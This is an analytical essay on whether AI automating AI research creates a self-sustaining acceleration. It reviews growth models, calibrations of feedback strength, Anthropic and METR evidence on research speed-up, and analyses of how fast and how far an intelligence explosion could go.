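Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small training runs to work out how developers should divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Many developers may have followed their rule until 2022, when another team showed that it called for too little data. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for training runs of the size used in 2023, switching to the better rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing power.

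### Algorithms that need large training runs

Gundlach and colleagues investigated the sources of progress in software. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time to see how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers used before 2017. Including published estimates for improvements the team could not test, the total gain was a factor of about 76, far below the earlier estimate.

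The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continued to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain at that scale. Multiplying this by 3.7 for better use of data and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of roughly 3,400.

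If a laboratory had always owned a fixed set of chips as large as those of 2023, it would have received the whole 352-fold gain when the Transformer appeared in 2017. Later improvements would have added a factor of about ten over the next six years, or less than 50 percent a year. Actual progress looked faster and smoother because the Transformer became more valuable each time companies used more chips. A method that credits researchers with all of this progress will overestimate r for a world where the supply of chips has stopped growing.

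The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The accounting stops in 2023 and leaves out models that reason at length before answering, an advance that another study estimated was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. But the experiments themselves showed some dependence on scale, without any extrapolation.

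Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what such dependence could do to the feedback loop. Let T be the computing power used for training and let capability be

C = min(A, T) × T.

With T at 100, raising software efficiency A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training runs are too small for the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000 without any new research. Once A reaches T, the elasticity of capability with respect to software drops from one to zero, and the loop through software stops until someone adds chips.

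The same history has another possible explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more computing power than anyone yet had, and no way to test them. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers might instead look for ways to get more out of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that university laboratories already do this to some extent. Both explanations fit the past, because computing power grew throughout. They imply different outcomes if it stopped growing, so more data from periods of growth will not show which is right.

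### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can cause a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates by itself for a while and then stalls. Suppose that training a system takes two processes whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. At first, the first process takes 10 hours and the second takes 90. AI can improve only the second. Let it do so at the rate dA₂/dt = k × A₂^0.5 × A, so that improvements get harder to find but overall progress makes the AI better at finding them. The equations then give:

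| Gain in the second process | Total hours | Overall gain | Growth rate of A (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 3-fold | 40 | 2.5-fold | 120 |
| 10-fold | 19 | 5.3-fold | 88 |
| 30-fold | 13 | 7.7-fold | 36 |
| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2-fold | 8 |

Growth speeds up until the second process is three times as efficient as it was at the start, and then slows down. At the start, a one percent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.9 percent. By the last row, the same improvement adds less than 0.1 percent, because nearly all the remaining time goes into the process that AI can't improve. Anyone who measured the loop while growth was speeding up would correctly find a self-sustaining acceleration, but it wouldn't last.

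A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. But a second spurt could follow if AI learned to improve the other process as well.

### Low-hanging fruit

Even within one process, some improvements are easier for AI to find than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can only reach the lower part of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach everything. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

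share of apples left = h × e^(−uP − vR) + (1 − h) × e^(−uP),

where P and R are the amounts spent on people and robots, and u and v are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose the robot can reach 60 percent of the apples and picks ten times as fast for the same money (u = 0.1 and v = 1):

| Total spending | Apples left, robots only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 82% | 48% |
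| 10 | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

The robots are far ahead at first, but doubling the spending on them from 10 to 20 achieves almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 on robots and the rest on people. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. Standard research models don't capture this because they represent all existing knowledge with a single number, A, which doesn't indicate whether the easy improvements are already gone.

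In this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress rather than permanently faster growth. The jumps can still build on one another if the improvements AI agents find make the agents better at finding more. This loop sustains itself only if each gain in ability puts enough new improvements within reach to produce an even larger gain. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what current agents can find.

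The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides some evidence that AI systems have so far found shallower improvements than people have. By early 2026, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. People had found deep improvements such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a network during training. Muon saved 21 percent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and saved about one percent each. At the time, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could advance well-studied problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they got stuck.

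METR (2026) then estimated that a further one percent improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This progress curve comes from a single run. The agents also worked alone, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out that researchers normally use AI as a tool. The plateau fits the apple-picking model, but it doesn't show whether the loop will sustain itself. Testing that would require giving the same problem to successive generations of agents and checking whether each jump was larger than the last.

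### How much faster could research go?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much faster research would go if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. In his typical case, sigma between tasks is 0.5 and a third of the research budget goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. If the tasks that remain slow took a share s of the original budget, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/s², because laboratories move their money to those tasks.

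| What AI does with infinite productivity | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | × 1.44 |
| All of the non-labour tasks | × 2.25 |
| All of them and a quarter of the human tasks | × 4 |
| All of them and 90 percent of the human tasks | × 225 |

For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at the others. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. His evidence for a sigma of 0.5 comes from a study that compared teams with different members across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, so it did not measure what happens when machines take over tasks.

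Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models. By the formula, if AI made that labour free and everything else, mostly chips, stayed scarce, AI research would go 2.25 times as fast, which is a large one-time gain but not an explosion. There is no such ceiling if sigma between labour and chips is instead 2.58, as in Whitfill and Wu's first version. Jones's factors also describe an immediate change in speed and leave out the feedback from better AI to further automation. In Tadepalli's model, that feedback can keep growth accelerating if the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

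### Skills that are easy to check

Checking takes work too. Jones points out that when sigma is low, a mistake in one task can ruin the whole project, so research teams add checks. In some fields, checking takes almost no effort. A computer can measure in seconds whether a program runs faster, and software can verify many mathematical proofs. But finding out whether a medicine is safe or a business plan is sound can take years. Where checking is easy, it also produces training data, because an AI system can try millions of solutions and learn from those that pass.

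Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, the skill that improves algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research. Suppose the loop through narrow capability has a p of 1.2, software and broad capability both start out growing by 20 percent a year, and the elasticity of broad capability with respect to software falls by 0.3 percent for each one percent rise in A. After five doublings of A, software is growing by 40 percent a year and broad capability by only 14 percent. Software accelerates because p is above one, but broad capability slows because the falling elasticity reduces the 1.2 to 0.9.

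An acceleration of this kind could solve old problems in mathematics and computational chemistry without making much difference to messier work. Jones describes a second bottleneck in the wider economy, where the Baumol effect gives more weight to whatever improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. A gap between narrow and broad capability could explain those answers, but so could slow adoption.

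Whether the gap persists depends partly on data. One view is that most progress in algorithms lets systems learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage unlikely. But the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress has come from improvements in the data. Developers can filter poor text out of a training set only once, but they can keep making new practice tasks, and AI could help make them. Tasks without quick, reliable scores would still be the hardest to supply. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system working only to improve its scores on narrow tests might get around this difficulty by discovering how to learn from very few examples, then using that ability in fields where examples are rare.

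## How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research and concluded that it was growing but probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right, because feedback that is too weak to keep progress speeding up can still make it much faster.

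### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram in which each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, so multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding the products gives the growth exponent, p.

The version they calibrate has two loops. One goes straight from existing software to new improvements, which past discoveries can make easier or harder to find. In Jones's equation, its strength is 1 − β. The other runs through AI: better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. Together they give

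p = (1 − β) + λ × a × b,

where a is the response of research effort to AI capability and b is the response of capability to software efficiency. If beta is 1.2 and the loop through AI has a strength of 0.9, p is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, and progress slows down.

For p to exceed one, λ × a × b has to exceed β. Dividing both sides by β gives a test with three terms:

r × a × b > 1,

where r is the return to research, λ/β. The left side measures the strength of the feedback as a whole, meaning the size of the next gain in software efficiency relative to the last.

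The test doesn't require separate values for lambda and beta, which researchers can rarely estimate from historical data. It also doesn't require a theory of how people and AI divide up research, as long as someone can measure how much more research gets done when AI improves.

### Three measurable terms

If growth is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth rate by averaging the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by their shares of the research budget. In a laboratory that spends efficiently, each input's share equals its elasticity. Suppose half the budget goes to staff, who double in number, and half to chips, which triple. Research effort then rises by a factor of √(2 ×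 3), or about 2.45. If a laboratory does not spend efficiently, the shares still reflect what its managers believe each input is worth.

Another method starts from total research spending and adjusts for changing prices. A laboratory whose budget triples while its input prices fall by a quarter has quadrupled its research effort. But no ready-made price index suits AI research, because computing prices fall quickly and salaries do not.

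The value of b comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used to train them. Scores rise by about 6.5 points each time computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), so tripling it adds about 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling software efficiency would add the same amount.

The remaining term, a, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point, and they consider it the hardest to measure. The product of a and b doesn't depend on the index's scale. If Epoch AI put twice as many points on its scale, b would double and a would halve.

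### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Staff at leading laboratories and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. With b at 6.5, the feedback sustains an acceleration if a exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

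To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies did not clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI multiplies their output by four. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent a point. In logarithms this is ln 4/16 = 0.087, and the strength of the feedback is

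1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

To reach a strength of one over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort almost 12-fold.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What would change the number

Small changes in the inputs can move the result to either side of one:

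| Change to the calibration | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| The fourfold gain all came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| AI only doubled output | 0.28 |
| Staff output rose fourfold but is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The tenfold growth rate comes from a February 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list but do not use. That rate covers everything developers do to build a model, while the threefold rate covers only the main training run. Another estimate for the whole process is only 3.5-fold a year, which would give a strength of 0.64. The 2.5-fold rate is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the main training runs of the largest models.

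The first term also depends on growth being steady, and it may not have been. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason at length before answering. If software progress is accelerating, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort underestimates r. Suppose lambda and beta are both 1, so the true r is 1, and research effort triples every year. If the growth rate of software efficiency rises by 20 percent a year, the ratio is 0.83.

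The calibration may also err in the other direction. It leaves out growth in the computing power that runs AI researchers, although the share used this way at OpenAI rose 100-fold. If running them took an average of 5 percent of the research budget over those six months, and other inputs kept tripling each year, total research effort grew about 2.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The first term would then be about 0.7, unless software progress had also sped up.

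The survey figure needs the largest correction because it measures only what people produce. Research also uses chips, so a fourfold rise in staff output does not bring four times as many experiments. If staff account for a third of research effort, as their share of costs suggests, effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.59. The correction reduces the strength of the feedback from 0.56 to 0.19.

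A method that uses no survey gives a similar result. It calculates *a* by multiplying γ, the gain in AI labour from one more index point (0.15 to 0.3), by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. With an illustrative share of a tenth, the feedback has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Even at the highest value of γ, the strength would reach one only if half the budget went to running AI. However, both γ and the share are poorly known.

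So 0.56 is probably too high as an average since February 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has strengthened recently. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the gain came with the latest models, the feedback could be considerably stronger now than its average over the period.

The calibration also leaves out two loops, one through cheaper ways to run AI and one through earnings that pay for more chips. Both would add to the total, and the eigenvalue condition for linked sectors shows how to combine them with the main loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop through cheaper ways to run AI is currently weak, because AI agents soon reached a plateau in the NanoGPT contest. However, the value of b may be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips, since some of the best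 algorithms help only in larger training runs.

### Asking people how much AI helps

An influential METR study tested experienced open-source developers and found in 2025 that AI tools from early that year reduced their productivity. This is weak evidence about current tools. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 (Cunningham et al.).

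The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues call the figure "very likely to be an overestimate". They also divide it by the index gain of Opus 4.8, although the poll was about Mythos Preview.

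METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in its May 2026 review of a risk report by the company. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

By October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

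A 12-fold gain would match the threshold if it came over the 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The newer internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which spreads the gain over more points, so the figure does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold. The rise from about six to 12 is more informative, because the exaggeration cancels out if people exaggerate by the same factor each time. At the threshold, productivity doubles every 4.5 index points, so the self-reports imply feedback above one if the internal model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. This assumes that staff output represents all research effort. If staff contribute only a third of it, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

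### How much of the work AI does

Laboratories also publish figures on AI's share of their research, which are easier to collect but harder to convert into a growth rate. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

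Even if AI wrote code instantly, an engineer who used to spend 40 percent of their time writing code would get only 1.67 times as much done. Anthropic says code review has already become a bottleneck.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

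Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how each kind of task is done, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Outsiders therefore have to trust both Anthropic's records and its model's judgement of its own role. A scale with a few broad levels can also make a small change look large and sudden. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to AL4 at once.

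Human attention seems to limit how much of this work turns into progress. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that AI agents at the company work six times as many hours as its employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that those agents spend about 80 percent of each session waiting for a person to respond. If they never had to wait, they could do up to five times as much in each session, given enough chips to run them.

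Whether people can safely step back depends on how well AI chooses what to do next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments in real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared that step with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did so only about 20 percent of the time.

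OpenAI has published less of this kind of evidence. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

All these figures measure inputs to research, whereas METR's November assessment measured output. For 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's staffing, computing power and test results, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

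METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

The company's own estimates had been rising too. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The post also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes Anthropic has already crossed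 its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Lorica notes that the estimate of how much faster progress has become ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tests mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* mentions another of METR's caveats, that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

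Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

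A doubled pace does not require feedback above one. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate and the strength is below one, growth settles at

1/(1 − strength)

times its rate without feedback, or twice that rate at a strength of 0.5. If AI contributed nothing before October 2025, a pace of 1.9 corresponds to a strength of 0.47. If AI accounts for only 80 percent of the acceleration, the pace due to AI is 1.72 and the strength is 0.42. The full range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to strengths of 0.09 to 0.66, all below one.

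These figures assume that growth has settled at its new rate. After only a year, the rate may still be rising, and if feedback were above one, it would also double before rising further. To tell the two cases apart, METR would have to check whether the rate levels off while staff and chips keep growing as before. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

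## How fast and how far an acceleration could go

If the feedback became strong enough to keep AI progress speeding up, people would call it an explosion. That word combines three separate questions: whether growth speeds up, whether it is singular, and how far it goes before it reaches a limit. Growth could speed up for a year and then stall after a tenfold gain. It could also become ten times as fast in one step and stay at that rate, which would bring a decade of progress every year without further acceleration.

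### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When dA/dt = kA^p, any constant p above one makes growth singular, so speeding up and reaching infinity look like the same thing. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this depends on the formula. One exception is the equation for a Type I explosion, where growth keeps speeding up but stays finite:

dA/dt = kA × ln A.

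If A grows at the rate kA ln A, its logarithm grows exponentially. When k is such that ln A doubles every year, A is squared every year. Starting from 10, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, and 10^16 after four. A stock that started at 10 and grew a thousandfold every year would be at 10^13 by then. Growth at the rate kA ln A eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date because each squaring takes another year.

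To test any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. For f(A) = A^1.5, starting at A = 1, that time is 2 units. For f(A) = A ln A, the integral is ln(ln A), which grows without limit as A increases, so A never becomes infinite in finite time.

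Research might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number of colleagues. But a little duplicated work, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, would change the result. Ord would regard this kind of growth as a curiosity if the equations did not also leave something out.

### Generation time

In the equations, every gain immediately starts producing further gains. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help improve its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

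If every turn takes three months, there are four turns in a year and 40 in a decade. Squaring A each turn would take it from 10 to 10^16 within a year. But however large the finite gains are, A stays finite at every date, because only a limited number of turns have happened by then.

Now suppose the first turn takes three months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before. The times are 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, which add up to six months. Infinitely many turns fit into those six months, so A reaches infinity even if each turn adds only one unit.

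The turns also have to shrink fast enough. If they take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, their length falls towards zero, but their total grows without limit. A thousand turns take about 22 months and a million take about 43. Ord proves that growth is singular only if both the lengths of all the turns add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Solomonoff's argument about ever faster computers meets both conditions, but only because it sets no minimum length for a turn.

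Generation time differs from doubling time. If A is squared every three months, its doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Shrinking doubling times therefore indicate that growth is accelerating, but not that it is singular.

An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the software that organises its own work, whereas a better method for the main training run takes months and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. But the fast feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects them to run out of gains unless the slower parts improve too. Training runs, experiments that need time to give a clear result, and tests of the finished system all set a minimum generation time. AI could greatly reduce this minimum, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI could bring it arbitrarily close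 to zero.

If turns have a minimum length, growth can accelerate while they get shorter, continue at a steady and very fast rate once they reach that minimum, and level off when A nears some upper limit. Ord finds this sequence quite plausible. If each turn doubles A, for example, six-month turns give fourfold growth a year and one-month turns give 4,096-fold growth. Because growth can settle in this way, measuring p above one today would be only limited evidence about what comes later. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times.

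### Does retraining block an acceleration?

The most obvious obstacle to shorter turns is that developers train each new generation of AI from scratch, which can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not prevent it.

Developers can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable system, or to train an equally capable one in half the time. Suppose that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers can use a sixth doubling to halve the length of training, so that the whole cycle runs twice as fast. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, it takes two, so retraining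 causes the largest proportional delay in the fastest scenarios.

Forethought also tried a simulation in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025 when AI takes over the research. Half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. The results are the number of months until the model reaches infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
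|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay is much longer here because training runs are still long when research suddenly speeds up. If automation came gradually, laboratories could shorten their training runs as it progressed.

Both calculations allow training to become faster without limit. The first assumes that developers can always split a training run across more chips, and the second treats improvements as continuous instead of arriving with each new system. If training had a minimum length, an acceleration could still begin, but Ord's result implies that it could not end in infinite growth. Developers might avoid some of the delay by improving a finished system or making it cheaper to run, since neither requires training a new one from scratch.

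### How long until progress is ten times as fast?

It is more useful to ask when progress would reach some much faster pace than when the model reaches infinity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate this for research that AI has fully automated, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

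They use Jones's research equation and consider two extreme cases. In the efficiency case, all progress makes AI cheaper to run, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. In the capability case, all progress makes training more efficient, which gives the laboratory better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency doubles the value of each researcher, though they call this "potentially questionable". Research labour then rises in proportion to A in both cases, and

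growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

Averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research gives exponents of 1.40 for lambda and 1.01 for beta. Because lambda exceeds beta by 0.39, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 percent (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31), and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate increases tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, all 8.5 take about 17 months. A year of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

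A lambda of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although duplicated work normally keeps lambda at or below 1. Lowering lambda and beta in proportion keeps r at 1.39 but changes the result a great deal:

| Lambda | Exponent gap | Doublings needed | Gain in efficiency needed | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
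| 1.40 | 0.39 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.28 | 12 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 24 | 15-million-fold | 44 months |

With a low lambda, progress may reach the limits of software before it becomes ten times as fast. Progress may not accelerate at all, since the 90 percent ranges for r in two of the three areas extend below one.

The assumed starting pace could also be too slow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers once AI reaches that level, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If a workforce that large initially cut the doubling time to one month, as Eth and Davidson assume, the 17 months would become less than four.

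The calculation also ignores generation time. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the last takes about two weeks. The later doublings would therefore have to come from much shorter training runs or from improvements that don't need retraining. Chan and colleagues list both as possible workarounds but say it is unclear how far either can go.

### How many years of progress fit into one?

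Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, add a ceiling on software to the model. Three inputs determine their results:

- Full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast.
- The return to research, r, starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls as software approaches its limit.
- Software can still become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient.

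They measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent overall pace, which includes both better software and more chips. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so each tenfold gain in software counts as one year. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

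Fitting three years of progress into one would take ten doublings of efficiency, or one every five weeks. Fitting ten years into one would take 33 doublings, or one every 11 days. If each doubling needed a new training run, the ten-year case would be very hard to reach, while the three-year case would only require training to become a few times as fast as it is now. Ten years of progress would be impossible at any speed if software had room for only a millionfold gain.

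The room left for efficiency gains is the least certain input. In an online discussion of the paper, one author said he had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. He accepted the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would give more weight to really dramatic explosions.

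### Ceilings on software

If doublings keep getting shorter, raising the ceiling on software efficiency barely delays reaching it. On Chan and colleagues' numbers, software becomes a thousand times as efficient after 17.7 months and a billion times as efficient after 19.0, so the last millionfold gain takes less than six weeks. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the thousandfold gain takes 19 months and the billionfold gain takes 39. A minimum doubling time therefore matters most if the ceiling is very high.

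Ord points out that an explosion could stop far below the physical limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be much worse than the best algorithm. Progress could also stop earlier if the starting system had a flaw it could not remove. Different explosions might then end at different levels, and a system that had gone through one would not necessarily be close to a perfect reasoner.

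In Tadepalli's model, a ceiling on efficiency would end the acceleration even if AI kept gaining new abilities, because the number of AI researchers would stop growing. In Chan and colleagues' capability case, progress accelerates with no increase in the number of researchers, because they count a better researcher as several ordinary ones. Capability gains in Tadepalli's model only widen the range of tasks that the existing researchers can do.

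Training data might impose another limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the "Abstraction Barrier", a hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human work may stay within the concepts people already have. The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner bases it on the claim that computation cannot discover truly new concepts without an agent that experiences the physical world. That claim is hard to test, but a weaker version of the hypothesis is that AI systems above the human level would have no better human examples to learn from and would have to produce their own data. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because AI systems can already produce better data than people. This argument is strongest in fields where computers can check the answers.

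### How much is more intelligence worth?

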